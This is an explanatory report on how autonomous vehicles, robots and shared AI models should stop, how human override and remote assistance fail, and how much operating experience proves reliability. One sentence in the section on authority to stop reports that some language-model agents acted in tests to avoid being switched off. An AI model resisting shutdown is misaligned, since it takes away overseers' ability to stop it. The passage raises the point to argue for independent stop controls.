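| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 30 km/h, and its left front wheel then runs over her |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over with her underneath |
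| By about 5 | Remote staff connect to the car, which is still moving |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a degraded mode, and the car begins to slow |
| 8.8 | The robotaxi stops for good |

Exponent found that the car could have avoided hitting her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. Instead it struck her, then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 12 km/h, causing serious injuries. Without the degraded mode, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

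The car moved again because its software had misclassified the collision. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software decided whether to pull over or stay put based on who was involved, where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. It located the impact using the objects it had been tracking just beforehand. By then it was tracking the woman only intermittently, and the car's own body largely hid her from the lidar. The software classified the frontal collision as a side impact, for which the response was to pull over. Cruise lists a mapping error as a contributing factor, because the software did not detect that the car was already in the outermost lane.

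A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so the system worked as built but could not handle the situation.

Remote staff saw the collision and the pull-over, but Cruise's incident team first rated the crash as minor. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day. According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise played or tried to play the full video at those meetings, but poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing it, and Cruise never mentioned the dragging aloud. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

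Cruise then recalled the collision-detection software in 950 driving systems and wrote that its update would have kept the car stationary. It estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If 950 cars each drove 20 hours a day at an average of 15 miles per hour, they would cover 10 million miles in five weeks and 100 million in about a year. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, after Cruise had left the robotaxi business (*ODI Resume*, 2025).

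### Moving after a collision

The pull-over was supposed to make the car safer, but doing it safely required detecting whether anyone was underneath. Koopman argues that the car should not move until the position of every vulnerable road user is unambiguous, including anyone who might be under it. Under this rule, the Cruise car would have waited for evidence that nobody was in its way, instead of moving because it had not recognised a person there.

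Koopman also recommends that the car wait briefly for remote assistance after a collision, even if it blocks traffic. Cruise had faced heavy criticism for stranded cars, and he suggests that this may have encouraged a design that cleared the road quickly. His account relies on reports that Cruise paid for and partly redacted, but the events they disclose are damaging even without the redacted material.

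Waiting can also cause injuries. In the illustrative motorway figures, a car standing in its lane has 10 serious crashes per 10,000 events each minute, so a five-minute wait leads to 50. The car should still wait if someone is trapped after 1 collision in 100, because moving at once would injure 100 people per 10,000 collisions. If someone is trapped after only 1 in 1,000, moving would injure 10, so the car should clear the lane. On the quiet street, the same wait leads to only 0.5 serious crashes, so waiting is better in both cases. The case for waiting was very strong for Cruise's car, which was on a city street and had just hit something its software flagged as a possible vulnerable road user.

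Engineers can do this hazard analysis before the car drives. For each stopping manoeuvre, they list the information the car needs, which sensor supplies it, and whether a collision could hide or destroy it. In Cruise's case, they would have had to ask which sensor covers the space under the bumper, where the lidar had a poor view.

### Staying stopped

A stopped machine may need energy for hours. After the Fourth of July fireworks in 2026, heavy traffic trapped dozens of Waymo's robotaxis in and around San Francisco's Presidio park. Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that several ran out of charge and crews had to tow them. Many people in the area also lost mobile phone service, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Koopman told the station that a car without communications cannot get help,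 and that a few dozen remote assistants could not free 100 cars at once.

Waymo blamed "extreme traffic congestion" and has not published the cars' battery levels, but a rough calculation shows how a robotaxi can run out of charge in traffic. With 5 kilowatt-hours left, a car that uses 0.25 kilowatt-hours per kilometre can drive 20 kilometres, which looks like enough to reach a charger. But if its computers, sensors and air conditioning draw 3 kilowatts, the battery will be empty after 100 minutes of standing still. An operator that plans its reserve in kilometres will not account for the energy used while the car is stopped.

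While stopped, the car could save energy by switching off whatever it doesn't need, such as the air conditioning in an empty cabin. It still needs its hazard lights, its data link and enough charge to move out of the way of an ambulance. A sensible rule would send the car to a parking place while it can still drive there, allowing for time in traffic as well as distance.

Keeping a stopped nuclear plant safe takes far more effort. The fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction ends, and Electrical Engineering Portal notes that operators still have to remove this decay heat. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, three reactors shut down correctly after an earthquake but melted down after a tsunami knocked out the power for their cooling.

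### Legged robots

Cutting power to a standing humanoid robot cannot make it safe, because its motors keep it upright. *Beyond the Collision*, a vendor's article in Machine Design, warns that a category 0 stop can make a walking robot fall and create a worse hazard than the one that prompted the stop. A 60-kilogram robot whose centre of mass falls 0.8 metres releases about 470 joules. If it first sits down, leaving a drop of 0.2 metres, the fall releases a quarter as much energy.

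Agility Robotics, an American manufacturer, has adopted this approach. Its Digit 5, announced in September 2026, can stop or sit when people come close, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Earlier Digits had to work behind barriers. At an earlier trade show, Melonee Wise, then the company's chief product officer, complained that humanoids lacked even a basic red stop button (quoted in Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion*).

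A robot carrying a heavy box may be unable to sit or stand still safely in mid-stride. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines a state as safe-stoppable if a given fallback controller has at least a chosen probability of bringing the robot from that state to a stable stance within a time limit, without a fall, a forbidden collision or an overstretched joint. This is the same as the switching invariant, except that it requires a minimum probability of stopping safely instead of a guarantee.

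The researchers trained a neural network to recognise such states on a Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints. They recorded the robot as it picked up an object from a conveyor cart, carried it to another place and put it down. They then replayed thousands of moments from the recording in simulation and triggered the stop at each one to see whether it succeeded. Most failures occurred while the robot was picking up or putting down the object. Its feet were usually still, but its upper body hit something as it moved into the stopping posture. The fallback controller could balance the robot but had no information about its surroundings, so the stop itself caused the collision, much as the pull-over did in San Francisco.

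| Test | Unsafe states recognised | Safe states recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, strictest threshold | 99.4% | 62% |
| Simulation, middle threshold | 94% | 94% |
| Simulation, most lenient threshold | 82% | 99% |
| Recordings from the real robot | 94% | 70% |

Sun and colleagues overstate their result when they argue that a detection rate above 99 per cent satisfies safety integrity level 2. The rate comes from a simulation, at a threshold that also rejects 38 per cent of safe states. In only five runs on the real robot, the monitor missed about 6 per cent of unsafe states, which would fall in level 1 even if nothing but detection could fail. In another simulation, high floor friction reduced the recognition of unsafe states from 89 to 75 per cent, because the robot tripped over its own feet when it braked. A factory would therefore have to test the stop again after changing its floor.

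The robot's posture also affects which stop category applies. A robot that stands upright after stopping still needs power, as in a category 2 stop, and wenglor says a machine may not use that category in an emergency. A robot that sits down and then switches off its motors performs a category 1 stop, which seems the better goal where there is room to sit.

BSI, the British standards body, explains that the standards for industrial robots and driverless trucks do not cover robots that balance actively. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is preparing one that does, ISO 25785-1, and listed it as a committee draft under consultation in mid-2026. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* gives a three-year timetable from July 2025, which suggests publication in mid-2028. The draft covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict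 its access, so it will not specify how a robot should stop in a home.

Robotics and Automation News (2026) describes a Chinese standard under which a humanoid that loses its connection or meets an unfamiliar situation must default to a safe state, for example by freezing or slowly lowering its arms. Freezing is safe only if both feet are well placed, because a robot that locks its joints in mid-step will topple. In August, China's industry ministry proposed at least 100 humanoid standards by 2028, as reported in Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). On 2 December the ministry announced a consultation on plans for mandatory standards, including ones for electrical and mechanical safety, according to Xinhua.

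### Switching off a shared model

Hospitals, warehouses and chemical plants may all use the same AI model through one provider. If the provider discovers a dangerous fault and switches the model off, every service that relies on it loses it at once, which is a common-cause failure.

Suppose hospitals use such a model to spot patients who are getting worse. For every 10,000 patients, the model misses 6 cases when it works properly and 9 when it is faulty. Without a model, nurses miss 10 if they have practised the manual checks and 15 if they have not. These figures are illustrative, but they show how switching off a faulty model can harm patients. The hospitals should keep using it with a warning until they have something better, such as the previous version, which might miss 7. If the fault made the model miss 30, they should switch it off at once, even if the nurses had not practised.

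To make this choice, a hospital needs to know how well it performs without the model. It can find out by running a ward without the model for a day, with extra staff on hand. The exercise also lets staff practice their manual skills.

The substitute must also keep working through whatever takes the original model offline. A smaller model from the same provider may go offline at the same time, and a competitor's service may fail if hundreds of hospitals switch to it in the same hour. A simple rule-based alarm on the hospital's own computers is less accurate but avoids both problems. The provider can reduce the load on substitute services by withdrawing the model from one group of customers at a time.

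Machines that act on a model's output also need a planned way to stop. In *Physical AI Safety*, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) calls on automation teams to define approved exit states for autonomous robots, so that a robot responds correctly when someone withdraws its authorisation. A robot with an empty gripper can stop where it is, but one holding a container of acid should put it down first. A plant that relies on a model to plan a chemical batch may have to finish the batch under a fixed recipe if the model is shut down, because the half-mixed contents could overheat.

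The machine has to store the exit instructions locally, since the provider's server may become unavailable. The instructions should also distinguish an order to accept no new tasks from an order to stop immediately, and name the people who may give each one.

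## Human override and remote assistance

When a machine's own safeguards fail, its designers often count on a person to step in. That person has to notice the problem, understand it, have the time to act, have the authority to act, and have a control that works without the failed software. If each of these five conditions holds 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the override succeeds 77 per cent of the time (0.95⁵). It then fails on nearly one demand in four, while even the least strict safety integrity level allows no more than one in ten.

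### Takeover times

Most measurements of how quickly people take over from automation come from driving simulators. *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. Averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds. Drivers were slower if they had been holding a phone or looking at something else, and faster if the situation was urgent or they had already practised a takeover.

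A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 81 metres in 2.7 seconds, and the car with the muddy camera had only 15 metres to spare. Some drivers also take much longer than the average. When Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers to take over in a simulator with no emergency, the drivers took from about 2 to 26 seconds.

Drivers who have taken the wheel may still not be in full control. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. A handover therefore works much better for a predictable event, such as the end of a motorway, than for a sudden fault. The automation has to keep driving until the driver is ready.

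### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to correct the automated system's mistakes. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last few seconds:

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The system detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle |
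| 5.2 to 1.5 | It changes the classification several times |
| 1.2 | It recognises an imminent collision and starts a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, an alert sounds and the car starts to slow gently |
| 0.02 | The driver takes the wheel |

Each time the system changed the classification, it discarded the woman's earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was crossing. Uber had added the one-second delay to prevent false alarms from making the car brake hard. The driver was supposed to deal with real emergencies, but the system gave her no warning during the delay. Uber's system also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car.

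The car was travelling at about 70 km/h and was roughly 23 metres from the woman when the delay began. It hit her at 63 km/h, but braking at 7 metres per second squared from the start of the delay would have cut the impact speed to about 27 km/h.

The driver had been looking down at a television programme on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. When the system first detected the woman, the car was about 109 metres away and needed 27 metres to brake to a stop, which left about four seconds to react. However, a person might not have seen her that early because it was dark.

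It is hard to watch a system attentively for hours when it seldom makes mistakes. The NTSB criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly, and the company had cut the crew of each car from two people to one a few months before the crash. Uber's engineers had suppressed the braking because they assumed the driver was watching, but nothing in the car checked whether she was.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

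Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The aircraft's automation was conventional. A function called MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the main wings were close to a stall. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

On Lion Air flight 610, an angle-of-attack sensor read about 21 degrees too high, which caused MCAS, an automatic flight control function, to push the nose down. The captain corrected it with a switch on his control column, but MCAS started again five seconds after he released the switch. He countered it more than 20 times. Then he handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

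The day before flight 610, a different crew had the same fault in the same aircraft. They used two cut-out switches to disconnect the motor that moves the stabiliser, then flew on to their destination. This override worked and did not depend on MCAS, but the pilots of flight 610 never used it. Their manuals did not mention MCAS, and they also had to deal with a false stall warning and unreliable airspeed readings.

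The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 used the cut-out switches to cut power to the stabiliser motor. By then the aircraft was flying so fast, with the stabiliser so far out of position, that they could not turn the backup hand wheel against the force of the air. They restored power to the motor, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Investigators for a US House committee found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. MCAS could move the stabiliser about 1.1 degrees in four seconds and its full 2.5 degrees in just over nine.

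The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and acts only once each time they show a steep angle. Pilots can also counter it by pulling back on the control column. These changes make the crew's task much easier, which seems a better remedy than relying on pilots to diagnose the fault faster.

### Loss of skill

People who usually work with automation may get worse at working without it. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out possible growths. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

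According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, 19 experienced doctors performed 1,443 examinations without AI. They found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of those done in the three months before AI was introduced and 22.4 per cent of those done in the three months after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The researchers did not assign patients or doctors to the two periods at random, so a change in the patients or the season could also explain the decline. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that the doctors may have been more tired, since the total number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Three months also seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. The study is a reason to monitor how doctors perform without AI, but it is weak evidence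 that AI caused the decline.

Individual doctors would struggle to notice such a decline in themselves. Detecting a fall from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent with 80 per cent probability takes about 800 examinations before and 800 after. The doctors in the study averaged 34 unassisted examinations each in the later three months, and at that pace 800 would take six years. Hospitals therefore have to pool results across doctors and keep some examinations free of AI so that they can measure unassisted performance.

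### The San Francisco blackout

A robotaxi has no driver to take over, so the nearest equivalent is a worker in a remote office who responds to the car's requests for guidance. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from remote staff and waits for their answer before going.

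Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They had little trouble in the first few hours, but from about 5 p.m. requests for remote assistance far exceeded their usual volume and answers came late. Some cars waited at dark junctions. At 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its ride service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or recall them to the depot.

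Waymo's fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. In over 96 per cent, the car ended up driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion and other drivers' erratic behaviour. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reports that the company at first refused to give the number of stalled cars, calling it a trade secret.

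The city gave its own account in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which also speaks for the fire, police and emergency departments. The two accounts differ on several points:

| | Waymo | City |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the trouble | Requests surged at about 5 p.m. | A car obstructed firefighters at the substation at about 2:20 p.m. |
| Cars moved by emergency crews | 2 | At least 4 |
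| After 5:55 p.m. | Service suspended, cars parked or recalled | Most reports of blocked roads came between 6 and 8 p.m. |

During power outages in San Francisco, emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes. One stalled driverless car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building in Chinatown, and the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive about it. The city counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and seven of the 42 blocked public transport.

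SFMTA concedes that its records cannot separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout, and believes that busy staff left many incidents unrecorded. Waymo's 96 per cent is also less reassuring than it looks, because a car that blocked a road for half an hour and then drove off would count as a stop that resolved itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that Waymo declined at a hearing in March to disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

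Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the jam of Waymo cars looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in their software. But the software did make the cars wait where they stood. Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution in its early days and that they had worked in smaller outages. It adds that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day.

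In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith suggests a stricter test for level 4 of the industry's automation scale, at which the system provides its own fallback. A car meets level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits for help. If it merely pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not, he says level 3 is arguably the better label.

### How a queue of requests grows

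The wait for remote assistance grows sharply even before requests exceed the workers' capacity. Suppose ten remote workers each need an average of 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. If 16 requests arrive each minute, at random moments and with randomly varying handling times, the average wait is about 6 seconds. At 19 a minute, it is about 50 seconds.

If a blackout raises the rate to 25 requests a minute, the queue grows by five every minute. After 55 minutes the operator suspends service, and the rate falls to 15 requests a minute.

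| Minutes since the surge began | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 2.5 minutes |
| 30 | 150 | 7.5 minutes |
| 55 | 275 | 14 minutes |
| 80 | 150 | 7.5 minutes |
| 110 | 0 | Seconds |

The queue takes as long to clear as it took to build up. That may be why the city received most of its reports after Waymo had suspended service. In this example, three more workers at the start would have stopped the queue from growing, so an early alarm is very valuable.

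In a real queue, a waiting car does not send further requests, which slows the growth, but it can block other cars that then need help too. Smith noticed robotaxis blocking one another in images of the jam, and he warns that delays can spiral if the system for sorting requests is poor. If workers answer strictly in order, a car that stops in front of an ambulance in minute 55 waits 14 minutes, the same as any other car that stops then.

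Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", a Waymo director said (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). If this removed 40 per cent of the requests in the example, ten workers could handle the rest. Marking an area also removes a human check, so its safety depends on how often the staff used to answer "no".

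The change helps only with dark signals, and later jams had other causes. Holiday traffic trapped dozens of Waymo's cars in July 2026. In November the company paused its San Francisco service after several cars failed to get through flooded streets, according to *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026).

### The capacity of remote staff

In February 2026, about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). If the number was similar in December and all of them had worked on San Francisco alone, there would still have been only one for every 12 cars in the blackout area. But not everyone on duty could have helped, because the system matches each request with someone certified for that kind of task, according to Waymo's letter to Senator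 Edward Markey.

The company writes in the same letter that assistants answer within seconds on average and that the cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an assistant replies. These figures describe ordinary days, when requests from different cities arrive more or less independently, whereas in a blackout hundreds of cars request help with the same problem within the same hour.

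Waymo had 4,000 cars by October and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). At February's ratio of about 70 assistants to 3,000 cars, it would then need about 470 assistants on duty. For 70 to be enough, requests per car would have to fall by 85 per cent. Waymo expects requests per mile to keep falling, but outsiders can't check this. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies he questioned refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in.

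That investigation also criticises the delay in the data link to Waymo's assistants in the Philippines. The median delay is 250 milliseconds each way, compared with 150 for assistants in the United States. Such delays matter when a person is steering from a distance. Tesla allows its staff to drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour, a speed at which it travels about a metre in 250 milliseconds. When a worker only answers questions, the time spent in the queue matters far more than the delay in the link.

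Remote staff can also be wrong. The NTSB found that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The companies say their cars reject unsafe advice, but a car that requests help because it cannot interpret a scene may also be unable to detect bad advice. Staff may also fail to understand what is happening even when they are connected to the car, as Cruise's staff were while their car was still dragging the pedestrian.

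The safest systems do not rely on remote assistance to prevent injury. Aurora (2026) says it has made this a safety requirement for its driverless lorries. If no assistant responds, the lorry should carry out a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the motorway. Robotaxis in a city need an equivalent that hundreds of them can use at once without filling every nearby parking space.

### Authority to stop

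The people who can see a danger are often not the ones who can stop the machine. The firefighters in San Francisco could see the car in their way but had to ring the company. The company could reach every car but did not know which ones mattered most. It makes sense to give each group a stop that matches what it knows:

| Who | What they know best | Suitable power | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Conditions on the spot | Stop their own machine | Stopping in a dangerous place |
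| Operator | The state of the whole fleet | Stop one machine, a group or all of them | One mistake or stolen password affects every machine |
| Emergency services | The scene of a fire or crash | Move or disable machines nearby, close an area | Impostors, unfamiliar controls |
| Regulator | Incidents across companies | Restrict fleets, places and conditions | Too slow for an emergency |

A 2024 California law, summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1777* (2024), lets emergency crews reach a human operator within 30 seconds and have a driverless car immobilised or moved. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules that let local officials close an area electronically and require companies to direct their cars to leave within two minutes. The rules also give emergency crews access to manual override systems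 and let the state limit a company's fleet size, speed, location or operation in bad weather.

Ordering autonomous cars to leave an area works only if they can still move. During the blackout, the city sent Waymo two messages to avoid the area around the burning building, but a car was still blocking the street. A manual control is the better backup because it does not depend on the hotline or the data link. California bill SB 1246 would extend such controls to tow operators. It would also require companies to clear an obstruction within five minutes if the car can drive, or within 30 minutes if someone has to retrieve it.

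Giving more people the power to stop a machine creates more opportunities to misuse that power. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. In Poland that August, saboteurs stopped about 20 trains by transmitting the railway's emergency stop signal, a sequence of three tones that anyone with a suitable radio could send. A password would have prevented this, but it could also delay a railway worker who needs to stop a train at once.

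The amount of checking should depend on how many machines an order affects. A red button in one car needs no check, because a mistaken press stops only that car. But if 20 employees can each order a fleet-wide stop, and each does so by mistake once in 50 years, the fleet will stop needlessly every two and a half years on average. Requiring approval from a second person who catches nine out of ten mistakes would reduce this to once every 25 years, though it would delay the stop by perhaps a minute in a real emergency. Any employee should still be able to stop a single car without approval.

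A stop control must work even if the AI model does not cooperate, because in tests some language-model agents have acted to avoid being switched off. In a chemical plant, the stop control could cut the model's connection to the valves and switch them to a fallback controller, whatever the model is doing.

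## How much operating experience proves reliability

The most direct evidence that a safety-critical system works is a long record of operation without a serious failure. Companies quote such records in miles or flight hours. The rarer the failure has to be, the longer the record must be, so a total that sounds large may not be enough. A short formula gives the minimum amount of operation needed, assuming no failures occur.

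### The exposure formula

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). To show with confidence C that the true rate is below λ, testers need a run so long that a system failing at rate λ would have only a 1 − C chance of completing it. Setting e^(−λt) equal to 1 − C gives

t = −ln(1 − C) ÷ λ.

To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system meets a required average time between failures, a failure-free test has to last about three times that long, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. For civil aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, that means 3 billion hours, or about a century of flying by a fleet of 10,000 aircraft.

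| Required limit | Failure-free hours, 95% confidence | Failure-free hours, 99% confidence | Time for one copy at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One failure in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 46,000 | 3.4 years |
| One in 10 million hours | 30 million | 46 million | 3,400 years |
| One in 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 342,000 years |

Confidence of 95 per cent means that a system right at the limit would have had only a 5 per cent chance of such a clean record. It is easy to misread this as a 95 per cent chance that the system is good enough. The formula assumes that the system stays the same, that the test conditions match real use, and that one hour's result does not affect the next.

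A single failure during the test raises the multiplier from 3 to 4.7, and two raise it to 6.3. Even a system that fails half as often as the limit allows has only a 22 per cent chance of completing the 95 per cent test without a failure.

### Road deaths per mile

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) recount the result in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a driverless car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that it was at least as safe as the average driver. The death rate varies from year to year, but as it rises from 1.0 to 1.4, the required distance only falls from 300 million to 214 million miles.

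A real test programme of that size would probably include some deaths. If a car is 20 per cent safer than human drivers, proving that it is safer at all would take about 5 billion miles of driving, with about 43 fatal crashes. Google once presented 1.4 million miles of road testing to the US Congress, about one two-hundredth of the distance needed even if no deaths occurred.

### The limits of testing and debugging

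*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long testers should expect to wait for a computer's first failure if its probability of failing in a ten-hour mission is 10⁻⁹, or about one failure in 10 billion hours.

| Copies on test | Expected wait |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
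| 10,000 | 114 years |

Fault-tolerant computers were so expensive that testers could rarely afford more than ten. Robotaxi companies operate thousands of copies of their systems, and passengers help pay for the driving, so the companies can gather evidence of reliability more easily, though the public bears the risk while they do.

Testers also repair faults as they find them, and reliability growth models extrapolate the improvement by fitting a curve to the failures seen so far. In one program that Butler and Finelli examine, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six bug removals. On the fitted line, each removal makes the program about four times more reliable, so it would reach the target after 23 removals.

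But testers can remove a bug only after it has caused a failure. The twenty-third bug would take about 107 trillion inputs to cause one, or 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These estimates are optimistic because they assume that a trend seen over six bugs continues while the failure rate falls by another 11 orders of magnitude.

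*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why debugging has diminishing returns. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and those that remain are harder to find and improve reliability less when fixed. In data the paper cites from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

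They also ask what a clean record should mean to an observer with no earlier opinion of the system. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of another t failure-free hours is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t).

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for 1,000 more without failure, and a 1 in 11 chance of running for 10,000 more. Even odds of a billion failure-free hours therefore require a billion hours of failure-free operation beforehand.

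A good development method does not make up for too little operating experience. If a method has produced ten ultra-reliable systems in ten attempts, similar reasoning gives a (10 + 1) ÷ (10 + 2), or 92 per cent, chance that the next will be ultra-reliable, and a 1 in 12 chance that it won't. Few methods have even that much evidence behind them. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 itself recognises the difficulty of demonstrating ultra-high reliability through statistical testing.

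Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, find their basic message still valid after two decades. Cheaper computers had made far more simulated testing possible, but this shifted the doubt to the simulator and to the test oracle, the program or person that decides whether each answer is right. They also explain that the limit on what anyone can prove depends on the system and the evidence engineers can collect about it, and reject the common reading that they had set a fixed numerical limit.

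### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. Bayesian inference represents this knowledge as a prior, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate, and then updates the prior with the test results. When there are few or no failures to learn from, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and nobody can justify an exact probability for every possible rate. Conservative Bayesian inference therefore requires only a partial prior and fills in the rest pessimistically. Zhao and colleagues apply it to driverless cars as follows:

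1. The assessor states a probability θ that the car already meets an engineering goal, a death rate of at most ε. In their example θ is 90 per cent and ε is 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile, a hundredth of the human rate.
2. The assessor chooses the limit p that the driving should demonstrate. Here it is the human rate, 1.09 × 10⁻⁸.
3. The method considers every prior that fits the assessor's claim and picks the one that gives the least confidence. If nobody has died, this prior puts 90 per cent of the probability exactly at ε and the other 10 per cent just above p, where an unacceptable car is hardest to detect.
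4. Each mile without a death slightly favours the better car. After n such miles, the odds that the car meets the limit are [θ ÷ (1 − θ)] × e^((p − ε)n).

The odds start at 9 to 1, and 95 per cent confidence requires 19 to 1. The driving therefore has to multiply the odds by about 2.1, which takes ln(19/9) ÷ (p − ε), or 69 million miles. That is a quarter of the 275 million in the classical calculation. The same formula shows how much of the saving comes from the prior:

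| Confidence in the engineering goal before driving | Miles without a death needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who is already 95 per cent sure needs no driving at all, so the argument depends on the reasons for that belief. It is a very strong claim to be 90 per cent sure, before any road testing, that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing such confidence on a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional methods, and on how often similar verified systems turned out to be sound. In an earlier version of the work, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) say that justifying priors strong enough for the safety levels people want from these cars is an unsolved problem.

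With the same 90 per cent prior, a single death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The increase is so large because, after a death, the least favourable prior is one in which a car that meets its goal would be close to perfect, which makes the death strong evidence that this car missed the goal.

### Correlated tests

These calculations treat every mile as an independent trial, but a car that gets through one mile of light traffic on a dry road will probably get through the next. A thousand such miles provide less evidence than a thousand miles drawn at random from all the conditions the car will meet.

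*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the conservative method to include doubt about whether tests are independent. In one example, a system passes 100,000 tests. An assessor certain that the tests are independent can be 99 per cent confident that the failure probability is below 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. If the assessor allows a 0.35 per cent chance that the results are positively correlated, the limit rises to 0.1, about 2,000 times higher.

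Such a small doubt has this effect because passing more tests can't remove it. If every test were easy, or if the oracle overlooked failures, a poor system would pass them all. But a good system that fails once in 100,000 independent tests has only a 37 per cent chance of passing 100,000 in a row, and less than a 1 per cent chance of passing 500,000. Beyond some point, a perfect record looks more like evidence of a faulty test than of a good system, so further successes lower the assessor's confidence.

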